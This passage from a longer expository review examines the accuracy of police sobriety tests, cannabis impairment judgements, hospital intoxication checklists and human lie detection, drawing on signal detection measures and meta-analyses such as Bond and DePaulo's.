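| Base rate | 28% | 72% |
| Percent correct | 81% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 98% |
| Specificity | 88% | 71% |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 90% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.4 | −0.8 |

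The San Diego officers missed only four drivers who were over the limit, but they judged 24 of the 83 drivers under it (29%) to be over. They did much better overall than if they had always answered "over", which would have been right for 72% of all the San Diego drivers, although the estimate of their very high sensitivity rests on only those four misses. In both studies, officers leaned towards the answer that was right for most people, which was "under" in the 1981 laboratory study and "over" in San Diego.

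If half of the tested drivers were over the limit and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 77% of the "over" judgements would be right instead of 90%.

Stuster and Burns suggest that the true accuracy is as high as 94%, but they allow for measuring error in only one direction. They reach this figure by discounting ten false alarms. Nine of the drivers involved had BACs between 0.07% and 0.08%, which Stuster and Burns regard as within the breath tester's margin of error, and the tenth was under 21 and could not legally drive with any alcohol in the blood. Some of the drivers who tested just over 0.08% may really have been under it, but Stuster and Burns still counted all of them as hits.

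They also report 80% accuracy at a limit of 0.04%, but this figure is hard to rely on. That analysis includes 83 drivers whom officers had estimated to be below 0.08%, while the main results include only 63 such drivers.

### Whether the tests or the officers were accurate

The 91% figure describes experienced officers who used the SFST along with everything else they noticed. Stuster and Burns say in one place that estimates had to be based only on the tests, but in another that officers also used the driver's general appearance and speech. The officers also knew why they had stopped the car and were close enough to smell the driver's breath. The smell of alcohol is the report's example of a reasonable ground for suspicion. Officers carried breath testers throughout, and the researchers relied on signed promises, recorded times and occasional ride-alongs to prevent them from looking at a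 reading before making their estimate.

The errors suggest that this other evidence influenced the officers' estimates. In seven of the 24 false alarms, the officer estimated a BAC of 0.08% or more although the driver had shown fewer than four eye clues. One driver showed no eye clues and had a measured BAC of 0.043%, but the officer estimated 0.12%. In two of the four misses, the officer saw four eye clues but still estimated 0.06%.

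Stuster and Burns also scored each test by its clues alone, which comes closer to measuring the tests themselves.

| Test, scored by clues alone | Drivers | Percent correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal gaze nystagmus | 290 | 88% | 98% | 63% |
| Walk-and-turn | 271 | 79% | 92% | 47% |
| One-leg stand | 273 | 83% | 92% | 59% |

The walk-and-turn wrongly flagged more than half of the drivers who were under the limit. Most of them had probably been drinking, so some may have been unsteady at a legal BAC. Stuster and Burns accept that the SFST does not measure fitness to drive. They present it as a way to estimate BAC, and argue that other research has settled the separate question of how BAC is linked to dangerous driving.

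### Accuracy near the limit

Many of the San Diego drivers were easy to classify because their BACs were far from the limit. The drivers officers arrested had an average BAC of 0.150%, and those they let off with a warning averaged 0.044%. Hlastala, Polissar and Oberman (2005), in *Statistical Evaluation of Standardized Field Sobriety Tests*, reanalysed the San Diego data and concluded that the many very high BACs had inflated the 91% figure. Accuracy depended on the driver's BAC and was much poorer than that figure suggested. Hlastala and colleagues thought the tests were likely to be useful mainly for identifying people well above 0.08%.

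Smith and colleagues, summarising this reanalysis, put the accuracy at roughly 30–60% for BACs around 0.06–0.08%. Accuracy below 50% is worse than tossing a coin, but it is what one would expect if officers tend to judge drivers just under the limit as over it. The list of errors in the original report fits this explanation, since 14 of the 24 false alarms involved drivers with BACs between 0.06% and 0.08%.

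The San Diego drivers were those a specialist unit stopped and tested, so the original 91% figure may still be a fair forecast for a similar unit with similar drivers. An arrest there also led to a chemical test, which could correct a false alarm before anyone was convicted. The criticism matters most when a court hears the 91% figure in a case without a chemical test, or when an officer uses the SFST on drivers who have had one or two drinks.

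### Cannabis and the choice of ground truth

Police also use these tests on people suspected of taking other drugs, where it is harder to tell whether the result is correct. BAC is a reasonable if imperfect stand-in for impairment by alcohol, but cannabis has no equivalent. The amount of THC (its main intoxicating compound) in the blood does not correlate with how well people drive, and THC can remain detectable for days in regular users.

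Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2023) reported the most careful trial in *Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests*. They recruited 184 regular cannabis users in San Diego, excluded people whose medical conditions or other drug use might affect the results, and asked participants to abstain for at least two days. They randomly assigned a third of those enrolled to smoke a cigarette with 5.9% THC, a third to smoke one with 13.4% and a third to smoke a placebo with almost none. Driving and test results hardly differed between the two doses, so the researchers combined the two THC groups into one of 121 people and compared it with the 63 on placebo.

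Eleven officers then judged the participants without knowing who had smoked what. All were certified instructors in drug recognition, the highest level of American police training for this work. They used the walk-and-turn, the one-leg stand and three further tests: touching the nose with a finger, crossing the eyes to follow an approaching object, and standing with the head back and eyes closed while estimating 30 seconds. They left out the nystagmus test because cannabis probably does not affect it. The officers neither saw the participants drive nor interviewed them as they would a suspect.

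About 70 minutes after participants smoked, officers judged 81.0% of the THC group and 49.2% of the placebo group to be impaired. As a test of who had received THC, their judgements had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 50.8%. The officers could see some difference between the groups (d′ ≈ 0.9), but a judgement of "impaired" raised the odds that someone had smoked THC by a factor of only 1.6.

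Participants also drove in a simulator, and the researchers classed 68 of them as impaired on a combined driving score and 112 as not. Against this second ground truth, the officers correctly identified 55 of the 68 poor drivers (sensitivity 80.9%) but also judged 72 of the 112 others impaired (specificity 35.7%). Of the people they judged impaired, only 43% drove badly, compared with 38% of all participants. If the officers had judged everyone unimpaired, they would have been right more often overall (62% against 53%), though they would have missed every poor driver.

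The two specificities differ because the first is measured against whether a person had smoked THC and the second against whether they drove badly. Someone who smoked and still drove normally is a positive case in the first comparison and a negative case in the second. An officer who notices the signs of cannabis in such a person has correctly detected the drug, but this is a false positive in the second comparison. Neither comparison establishes who would have been dangerous on a real road. The simulator is only a substitute for real driving, and participants drove it about 40 minutes before the first sobriety tests and again shortly after them.

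Some of the signs that officers look for did little to distinguish the THC group from the placebo group. During the balance test, 79% of each group had eyelid tremor. The THC group judged 30 seconds slightly better than the placebo group did, although officers look for a disturbed sense of time. Swaying in the one-leg stand was more informative, occurring in 84% of the THC group and 56% of the placebo group.

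Marcotte and colleagues also asked the officers to guess which treatment each participant had received. Officers recorded a guess for 128 of the people they judged impaired, and guessed that 127 of them had smoked THC. They knew many participants were on placebo, yet almost never concluded that someone was simply bad at the tests. The researchers suggest this was confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already expects.

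The guesses alone do not prove it. Two-thirds of the participants had smoked THC, as had 76% of those judged impaired, so "THC" was the best single guess for a person who performed badly. The officers' confidence is harder to defend. They "strongly" believed that 95 of the 128 had smoked THC, when about a quarter of the people they judged impaired had received placebo. The same habit could be more harmful at the roadside, because an officer who smells cannabis in a car may blame the drug for clumsiness that the driver always has.

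Nobody fully understands why so many people on placebo failed. Those who failed did not differ from those who passed in age, sex, past cannabis use, THC in the blood or driving score. The scoring rules are part of the reason. Under the cut-offs developed for alcohol, 56% of the placebo group failed the walk-and-turn and 37% failed the one-leg stand, though only 28% failed both.

### Why other cannabis trials found fewer false alarms

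Earlier trials suggest that far fewer sober people fail. In Australia, Papafotiou and colleagues (2005) gave 40 people placebo, weaker or stronger cannabis cigarettes and classed anyone who failed at least two of the three tests in the SFST as impaired. Five minutes after smoking, 2.5% were classed as impaired after the placebo, 23% after the weaker cigarette and 46% after the stronger one.

Bosker, Theunissen and colleagues (2012), in *A placebo-controlled study to assess Standardized Field Sobriety Tests performance*, tested 20 heavy cannabis users in the Netherlands. Overall, 16% failed on a separate day before any treatment, and 30% failed two hours after smoking cannabis. On the walk-and-turn test alone, 58% failed before any treatment, but fewer (35%) failed after cannabis, perhaps because they had practised.

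In a third trial, Gilman, Schmitt and colleagues gave cannabis users a THC capsule on one day and a placebo on another (*Identification of ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) impairment using functional brain imaging*, 2022). A police officer certified in drug recognition tested them about two hours later and judged 64.5% of them impaired after THC and 21.6% after placebo. The table compares the four trials.

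| Trial | Police officers as judges | Impaired after THC | Impaired without THC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papafotiou (stronger cigarette, 5 minutes) | No | 46% | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Bosker and colleagues (2 hours) | No | 30% | 16% | 0.5 |
| Gilman and colleagues (2 hours) | Yes | 65% | 22% | 1.2 |
| Marcotte and colleagues (70 minutes) | Yes | 81% | 49% | 0.9 |

Police officers distinguished THC from placebo about equally well in the two trials, but those in the Marcotte trial said "impaired" more readily. Participants in that trial were twice as likely to have received THC as placebo, while those in the Gilman trial took each once. This may have made "impaired" seem a more reasonable answer in the Marcotte trial, but the trials also differed in the form of the drug, the timing and the tests, so this is only a possible explanation.

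Marcotte and colleagues point to two other reasons for the low false-alarm rates in earlier work. Research staff usually did the scoring, and in some trials participants had practised the tests before taking the drug. In their own trial, the share of the placebo group judged impaired fell with each repetition. A driver at the roadside normally does the tests for the first time, so trials that allow practice probably make the tests look more specific than they are in use.

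Gilman and colleagues used a different ground truth, counting people as impaired only if two clinical raters said so and a formula based on heart rate and self-rated intoxication gave the same result. The officer caught 83% of these cases but also judged 36% of the other cases to be impaired. Only 35% of the officer's positive judgements were correct, partly because the published figures imply that only about one in five of the judged cases met this strict definition.

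The tests can also miss a drug that affects driving. Bosker and colleagues describe earlier research in which a synthetic form of THC impaired driving on a real road about as much as a BAC above 0.08%, but the SFST detected nothing. Stimulants are a different problem because they don't necessarily make people unsteady. In an Australian trial by Silber and colleagues (2005), 20 people took amphetamines or placebo, and the SFST identified at most 5% of those on any of the drugs.

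### The longer drug-recognition examination

Police in the United States and Britain use a longer procedure for drivers they suspect of taking drugs. Its 12 steps include the SFST, an interview and a physical examination. Smith and colleagues put the training at about 100 hours. They report that in field studies the examiners correctly identify drug intoxication in about 64–95% of cases, and do better with cannabis than with stimulants.

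Those figures probably overstate how well examiners tell impaired drivers from unimpaired ones. The drivers are already under suspicion, often because they drove badly and then passed a breath test, so most of them have taken something, as most had in the study behind the 94% figure that Kane criticised. The examiner can also ask what the driver took, and if the driver answers honestly, the examiner doesn't need the physical signs. The laboratory usually confirms only that a drug is present, so an examiner who calls a driver impaired is counted as correct even if the drug has worn off.

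The Marcotte results show how large the first of these effects can be. If officers with a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 50.8% judge a group of arrested drivers, 90% of whom have recently used cannabis, about 94% of their positive judgements will be right. A field study of arrested drivers would report this figure. If the same officers judge a group in which only 10% have recently used cannabis, about 15% of their positive judgements will be right.

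Neither the Marcotte trial nor the Gilman trial used all 12 steps of the full examination, so it may still be better than the shorter tests. The officer in the Gilman trial was not allowed to ask about drug use. Marcotte and colleagues think the full procedure may be more informative and call for controlled studies of it.

### Hospital checklists

Emergency departments cannot easily ask injured patients to walk a line, so their checklists mostly cover signs staff can observe at the bedside. The results below come from the review by Smith and colleagues.

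Teplin and Lutz (1985) drew up an 11-item Alcohol Symptom Checklist, which covers signs such as impaired speech, poor coordination, sweating and reduced alertness. Its scores correlated with measured BAC at 0.85 in 357 emergency patients and 0.84 in another 315. But about three-quarters of the patients were sober and many of the rest were very drunk, and a checklist that only separates these two groups will produce a high correlation. Without the sober patients, the correlation fell to 0.77, which is still good, and it was weaker at low BACs and in regular drinkers.

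Forty years later, Olson (2025) had the doctors and nurses who estimated patients' BACs also fill in the checklist, and its scores correlated with BAC at only 0.25. About 65% of the patients probably had an alcohol use disorder, and leaving them out raised the correlation only to 0.36. The staff's own estimates did better, at 0.51. This may be because a checklist gives each sign a fixed value, whereas a nurse who knows that a patient drinks every day can allow for it, but the study does not show that this was the reason.

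A similar problem affects a scheme in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases that grades intoxication by signs such as the smell of the breath, coordination and cooperation. Cherpitel and colleagues (2005) tested it on 4,798 injured patients in 12 countries, and the clinicians' grades matched the measured BAC in 86% of cases. But 82% of the patients were sober, and the grades matched in 39% of cases among patients who said they had drunk in the previous six hours.

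The clearest case of raters agreeing without being accurate is a small study by Volz and Boyer (2014). Doctors and nurses assessed 30 patients with the St Elizabeth Intoxication Scale, which covers alertness, walking, speech, agitation and physical signs. Different raters gave almost identical scores, with an agreement coefficient of 0.94 out of 1, but the scores barely correlated with BAC (0.09). The correlation is imprecise because there were only 30 patients. Still, tolerance could produce this combination, because every rater would score the same heavy drinkers as sober.

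Agreement with expert opinion can mislead in the same way. The Hack Impairment Index scores speech, eye movements and coordination at the bedside. In Hack's 2014 study, its scores correlated at 0.82 with nurses' estimates of BAC. Supporters of the index count this in its favour, but the nurses' estimates were only moderately accurate. The index's correlation with actual BAC was 0.32 for patients who rarely came to the department and −0.04 for frequent visitors. A later study of 8,074 visits also found weak correlations.

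These results suggest that the checklists estimate BAC poorly, but they are weaker evidence on whether the checklists measure impairment. A low score for a tolerant patient at 0.25% could help a nurse decide whether the patient can walk to the bus stop, but it would be a poor guide for a doctor who needs to know the patient's BAC before giving a sedative.

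## How well can people tell lies from truths?

A breath test can show within minutes that an officer misjudged a driver, but no comparable instrument exists for lies, so courts rely on people who watch and listen. American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's manner of testifying, and one legal scholar summed up the official view as "lie detecting is what our juries do best". Bond and DePaulo (2006) quote that remark in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* and then test it. They pooled the results of 206 documents dated between 1941 and 2005, in which 24,483 observers judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 people.

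### The standard experiment

Researchers ask volunteers, known as senders, to lie or tell the truth, and usually record their statements. Strangers then watch, listen to or read each statement and judge whether it is a lie. Because the researchers told the senders when to lie, they have an unusually reliable record of which statements were lies.

In a typical study, 41 observers judged 16 statements, each made by a different person and lasting 52 seconds. Most observers were college students. In 343 of the 384 groups of observers, exactly half of the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50% on average.

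Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which observers knew the person they were judging, had received training from the researchers or could use an aid such as a polygraph. Their results therefore describe unaided, on-the-spot judgements of strangers, made without outside evidence.

### The main result

Observers classified 54% of statements correctly. They correctly judged 47% of lies to be lies (sensitivity) and 61% of truths to be truths (specificity).

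The average d′ was 0.24, far below the roughly 1 that police officers achieved in the cannabis trials. When an observer calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is a lie rise by a factor of only 1.2.

Accuracy varies little between studies. Half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%. The best group reached 73% and the worst 31%, but extreme scores came mostly from studies with few judgements, where chance has a larger effect. In the study with the most judgements (10,304), accuracy was 54.3%. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points.

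They still argue that people have some ability to detect lies. In standardised units the effect is about 0.40, larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. That comparison is correct, but a standardised effect is measured against the spread of the scores, so a small advantage looks substantial when scores are tightly bunched. The effect shows that people as a group do better than chance, but their judgements are still wrong 46% of the time, which is little help to a juror deciding about one witness.

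Yes-or-no answers might also understate observers' ability, because someone who feels a slight doubt may still answer "true". Bond and DePaulo checked this with 107 groups who rated honesty on a scale. In standardised units, the difference between the ratings of truths and lies was slightly smaller than in the yes-or-no studies.

### Truth bias and the veracity effect

Observers judged about 56% of statements true, although in most studies only half were. This tendency is called truth bias. In the signal detection model, it corresponds to a criterion (c) of about 0.2, a mild reluctance to say "lie".

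Truth bias makes observers more accurate at judging truths than lies, a pattern called the veracity effect. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* points out that this follows mathematically. Someone who believed every statement, for example, would judge every truth correctly and every lie incorrectly.

Because of this gap, percent correct depends on the base rate of lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine and Hee Sun Park published a formula for this in 2001, the usual average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate. As Levine explains in *Deception and Deception Detection*, accuracy therefore rises with the share of truths as long as people are truth-biased.

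The table applies the formula to 1,000 statements judged by an observer who correctly identifies 47% of lies and 61% of truths, the average rates. The last column gives the score of a person who believes every statement.

| Share of lies | Lies caught | Truths believed | Percent correct | "Lie" calls that are right | Believing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 of 100 | 549 of 900 | 60% | 47 of 398 (12%) | 90% |
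| 50% | 235 of 500 | 305 of 500 | 54% | 235 of 430 (55%) | 50% |
| 90% | 423 of 900 | 61 of 100 | 48% | 423 of 462 (92%) | 10% |

The observer is most accurate overall where lies are rare, but seven out of eight accusations there are false. Where nearly everyone lies, overall accuracy is below 50%, although an accusation is almost always right. The familiar 54% figure comes from the middle row, where lies and truths are equally common, and few places outside a laboratory have that balance.

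The calculation assumes that observers are equally trusting however common lies are. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have some idea of where lying is common and become warier there. Liars have similar intuitions and may lie where others are most trusting, which would make their lies harder to catch than the table implies.

Wariness by itself does not make people more accurate. In the studies Bond and DePaulo pooled, groups that caught more of the lies tended to believe fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo concluded that results differed between studies mostly because some observers were more suspicious than others, and little because some were better at telling lies from truths. The same seems to hold for trusting and distrustful people. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which generally more trusting people showed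 more truth bias but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

### Truth-default theory

Truth-default theory, set out by Levine (2014), is the most developed explanation of why people lean towards belief, even in experiments where they are told to look for lies. According to the theory, people normally take a statement as honest without considering whether it is.

*The Brunswik Lens Model*, an article on deception and autism, describes how people come to judge a message a lie. They believe what others say until something triggers doubt. If the trigger is strong enough, they become suspicious, temporarily stop believing by default and examine the message. They judge it a lie if the evidence passes a further threshold, and otherwise go back to believing. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and third-party warnings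 as possible triggers.

Levine argues that believing people by default is useful because most communication is honest. His surveys with Serota and colleagues suggest that most people lie infrequently and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. When only 10% of statements are lies, as in the first row of the table above, someone who believes everything is right much more often than someone who tries to judge each statement. However, someone who believes everything also misses every lie, which may be acceptable in ordinary conversation but not in a fraud investigation.

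Several findings fit the theory. McCornack and Levine found that warning people they might hear lies reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it, as Levine recalls in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*. Bond and DePaulo think the laboratory figure of 56% understates how trusting people are in daily life, because an experimenter makes observers consider whether someone is lying, which they would otherwise seldom do. People talking to the sender judged 65% of statements true, compared with about 56% for people watching the sender talk to someone else.

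Levine also reports a "probing effect", in which people are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker about it, but are no better at judging whether it is true. A trial lawyer who asks a witness "are you sure?" may therefore make the jury more likely to believe a lie. Levine limits the finding to simple questioning and says that strategic questions can improve accuracy.

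Truth bias may have other explanations. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed, and are reluctant to apply such a serious label to someone who appears calm. They also point out that the senders were trying to look honest, which accounts for some of the bias. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe Chris Street's adaptive-lie-detector theory, which holds that people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess. Since most communication is honest, the best guess is usually that a statement is true.

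Both theories predict that people lean towards belief in ordinary settings, but their predictions should differ where people have good reason to expect lies. People making educated guesses should then start guessing "lie", while Levine expects suspicion to weaken truth bias but not reverse it. The evidence on distrust is disputed. Stel and van Dijk report that people they had made distrustful became less accurate at judging both lies and truths. Levine doubts that this result is robust, because in earlier work suspicion made people worse at recognising truths and better at recognising lies, with little change in overall accuracy.

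*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses truth-default theory to reanalyse Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of using equal numbers of lies and truths in almost every study. The equal split is a weakness in the evidence. Only 41 of the 384 groups judged any other mixture, so the meta-analysis provides far more evidence for the middle row of the table than for the other two. Levine and colleagues tested the formula directly in 2006 and reported that accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths.

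### Sight, sound and text

Bond and DePaulo compared groups of studies that differed in what observers could see and hear, whether senders had a special reason to succeed, and the observers' occupations. The table gives the average for each group.

| | Judged true | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 52% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 59% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56% | 54.0% |
| Senders with no special motivation | 57% | 53.4% |
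| Motivated senders | 53% | 53.9% |
| Observers without relevant expertise | 56% | 53.3% |
| Expert observers | 52% | 54.5% |

Observers who could see a speaker but not hear the words were about as accurate as if they had guessed, whether the film showed the face or the body. People who had only sound did almost as well as those who had sound and pictures, so watching the speaker adds little to listening.

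Experiments that vary the medium within a single study are better evidence than comparisons between studies, which often differ in other ways too. These experiments gave the same result as the comparisons between studies. In ten such experimental comparisons, people who read a transcript of what the sender said were more accurate than people who watched a silent video, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who heard the words. Most of the information that helps observers therefore seems to be in what people say.

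Familiarity with the sender helps a little. Observers who had already seen the sender speak were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Observers were also slightly more accurate when senders had no time to prepare.

### Professional lie detectors

The pooled studies included 2,842 people whose work was supposed to have taught them about lying, such as police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, auditors and job interviewers. They scored about one percentage point higher than other observers, but this advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts did very slightly worse, but the difference was well within chance.

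The professionals seemed somewhat less willing to believe people, though the difference was not significant when both groups judged the same statements. If the difference is real, experience at work changes how readily they call a statement a lie more than how well they recognise lies. Another possible reason, according to Bond and DePaulo, is that students in these studies often judged fellow students and may have given them the benefit of the doubt, whereas professionals rarely judged members of their own group.

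Poor feedback may explain why experience helps so little in judging drunkenness, and it could also keep professionals from getting better at detecting lies. Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has long studied facial expressions, names poor feedback as one reason people fail to detect lies.

### Differences between observers and between senders

An average of 54% could come from a few excellent observers and many poor ones. Bond and DePaulo examined this in a second meta-analysis, published in 2008. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the analysis used 142 laboratory studies in which 19,801 observers judged 2,945 people.

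Observers' scores varied about as much as luck alone would make them vary. Luck has a large effect in short tests. If every observer had the same 54% chance of judging each statement correctly, more than one in six would still get at least 11 out of 16 right, or 69%. If a police force selected these people as gifted lie detectors, their average score on a second test would probably fall to about 54%. Observers did differ in how inclined they were to believe people, but this affects the kind of mistakes they make more than the number.

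The senders differed much more. Some people seem more honest than others, whether or not they are telling the truth. Levine and colleagues traced this to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, and concluded that an honest manner has little to do with actual honesty. An observer's judgement may therefore depend more on who is speaking than on whether the statement is true.

This means that the members of a jury or interview panel will probably all believe a liar who looks honest, and they may all disbelieve an honest person who seems shifty.

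Levine suggests that accuracy is consistently slightly above 50% because a small share of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while observers can do little better than guess about everyone else. For example, if one liar in six were completely transparent and observers guessed at random about everyone else, liars and truth-tellers alike, they would be right 54% of the time. The above-chance accuracy would then come from a few liars whom almost anybody would catch, rather than from a weak general ability to detect lies.

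### The claim that some people are "wizards"

Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist at the University of San Francisco, argued that a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. According to Payne's 2004 Washington Post story, *Test of Truth: If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*, O'Sullivan and her colleagues had tested more than 13,000 people, including lawyers, police officers and therapists, and had identified 31 "wizards". The volunteers watched up to three sets of videos of people talking about matters such as whether they had stolen $50.

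Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, replied that chance could explain these results. In an invented example, 13,000 people, each with the ordinary 54% chance of judging any statement correctly, take a test with ten statements. About 260 of them will get nine or ten right. If those 260 take a second ten-statement test and need eight correct answers to pass, about 23 will pass and appear to be wizards, even though all 13,000 people have the same ability.

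The calculation shows that a small number of high scorers in a very large pool is weak evidence of special ability. It does not show that O'Sullivan's 31 people were merely lucky, because her tests and pass marks differed from the ones used here. Stronger evidence would come from retesting the selected people with many new statements and counting only the new results. Only those who had been lucky would fall back to about 54%.

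In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008), who is not the Bond of the meta-analyses, showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He assessed candidates twice with four tests and identified two experts, both correctional officers at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, who had been more than 80% accurate in the first assessment. Repeated testing makes luck a less likely explanation, but two people are too few to show how common such ability is. It is also unclear whether they would do as well when judging people other than paroled felons.

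So some people may be exceptionally good at detecting lies, but they would be too rare to affect the average much, and a short test cannot reliably identify them. An institution that relied on its staff's reputation for spotting liars would have even weaker evidence of their skill.

### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Many researchers and police officers argue that high-stakes lies should be easier to catch. They reason that a murder suspect who lies to detectives, and may go to prison for life, should be more frightened and have to think harder than a student who lies about an opinion and has nothing to fear. *Police officers' beliefs about, and use of, cues to deception* takes this view and contrasts the poor results for low-stakes lies with what it calls consistent findings that police can detect high-stakes ones.

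The best-known evidence comes from *Detecting true lies*, in which Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed 99 British police officers videotaped true and false statements that suspects had made in real police interviews. None of the officers belonged to a specialist group already known for being good at detecting lies. Vrij (2004) gives their average accuracy as 65%, compared with about 55% for professionals in artificial studies.

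Officers who considered themselves experienced in interviewing suspects tended to do better, which is some evidence that practice can help when the task resembles the job. However, the officers who felt surest of their judgements were not significantly more accurate.

All the observers behind the 65% figure were police officers, so the study cannot show how much of the result was due to their expertise and how much to the suspects' lies, which might have been easy for anyone to spot. Researchers can also use a real statement only if other evidence has settled whether it was true. Such studies therefore leave out suspects whose lies were never exposed, who may include the best liars.

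In an earlier study by Vrij and Mann, described in Bower's *Some police see through killer's lies*, British officers watched the interrogation of a real murder suspect who spoke a language they did not understand. Some officers were consistently right about when he was lying, others did no better than guessing, and some did worse. They all judged the same man, so the results depend heavily on his behaviour. The spread of scores may also be partly due to luck.

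Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis offers broader evidence, although the "motivated" senders in most experiments had far less to lose than a murder suspect. In 20 studies that deliberately varied the senders' motivation, observers were slightly better at telling lies from truths when senders were motivated (a standardised difference of 0.17). Across all the studies, accuracy was 53.9% in those with motivated senders and 53.4% in those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

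Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. Observers who saw silent videos judged 54% of unmotivated senders truthful, but only 47% of motivated ones. Motivation made no difference to how truthful senders sounded. Bond and DePaulo think fear of being disbelieved makes people look like the popular image of a liar, even when they are telling the truth. If so, high stakes could harm an innocent suspect, who has as much reason to be frightened as a guilty one.

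Bond and DePaulo reject the objection altogether. They say that researchers have repeatedly blamed low accuracy on some flaw in earlier methods, corrected it and announced a better result, but have never reached an accuracy that would be of much practical use. They conclude that detection rates for high-stakes lies are also within a few points of 50%. The Mann study is an exception, and a promised reward in a laboratory creates much lower stakes than a criminal charge. It is reasonable to think that some serious lies are easier to detect than the average laboratory lie, but the evidence does not show that serious lies are easier to detect in general.

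Even if officers did judge 65% of statements correctly in police interviews, their impressions would not be reliable. If they misjudged lies and truths at the same rate, a judgement of "lie" would multiply the odds that a statement is false by 1.9, compared with 1.2 for the average observer. Where half of all statements are lies, 35% of the officers' accusations would still be wrong. Where one in ten is a lie, only 17% of their accusations would be right, compared with 12% for the average observer.

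A more serious limitation of the laboratory studies is that observers must judge at once, from the statement alone. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies later, through physical evidence, a third party or a confession. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which this took days, weeks or months. The 54% figure therefore does not apply to a detective who checks an alibi against a phone record.

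## Why is lying hard to see, and does training help?

Observers may be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give off too few usable signs. If observers look for the wrong signs, teaching them the right ones should help. If liars behave almost like truth-tellers, an interviewer would do better to find questions that make the two behave differently.

People's stated beliefs about lying favour the first explanation. In a survey of 58 countries, looking away was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51 of them, although research has found practically no link between eye contact and lying. But people may not know how they reach their judgements, so Hartwig and Bond examined which behaviours correlated with observers' verdicts in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011).

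### How the lens model works

Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot perceive directly. Observers cannot see whether a statement is a lie, so they judge it from cues such as hesitation or missing detail.

Each cue has two correlations, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Its validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its utilisation is its correlation with observers' judgements that someone is lying. The number of details in a statement has a validity of −0.20, meaning that liars give somewhat fewer details. Its utilisation is −0.37, meaning that observers tend, rightly, to suspect people who give few details.

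With several cues, the model needs two formulas. One combines the cues to predict who is lying, and the other combines the same cues to predict whom observers will judge to be lying. If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, then:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgements × match

Accuracy is the correlation between observers' judgements and actual lying. Each predictability is the correlation between one formula's predictions and what that formula is meant to predict. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when observers give the cues roughly the right relative weights. Because the two predictabilities and the match are multiplied together, weak cues limit accuracy however well an observer uses them.

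### What the four meta-analyses found

The first meta-analysis covered 153 groups of senders and 66 cues. The table gives its results for some of these cues beside their correlations with actual lying, from an earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues (2003).

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
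| Gives a plausible account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds direct | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Observers were most likely to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent, while eye contact was more weakly linked to disbelief than most other cues. Seeming competent had almost no connection with honesty, although that finding comes from only three studies with 90 people. If it is right, an honest but inarticulate witness is at a disadvantage. The correlations do not prove that observers relied on these cues, because someone who already doubts a speaker may also find the speaker less competent.

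The second meta-analysis compared how strongly each of 57 cues was related to lying (validity) with how strongly it was related to observers' judgements (utilisation). The two were positively correlated (0.59). Hartwig and Bond found no evidence that people took signs of honesty for signs of lying.

Those figures for validity and utilisation came from different sets of studies, so the third meta-analysis used 25 groups of senders for whom researchers had measured both. The average correlation between the two rose to 0.72, though it ranged from −0.68 to 0.97 across groups. Observers were more accurate where validity and utilisation matched more closely.

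The fourth meta-analysis estimated the terms of the lens model. The table compares these estimates with the averages from 249 studies of other kinds of human judgement.

| | Predictability of the truth | Predictability of judgements | Match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging lies | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Other judgements | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People weight cues to lying at least as well as cues in other tasks, but cues to lying are much weaker. Weighting them perfectly would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. The data therefore favour the second explanation, that liars give off too few signs.

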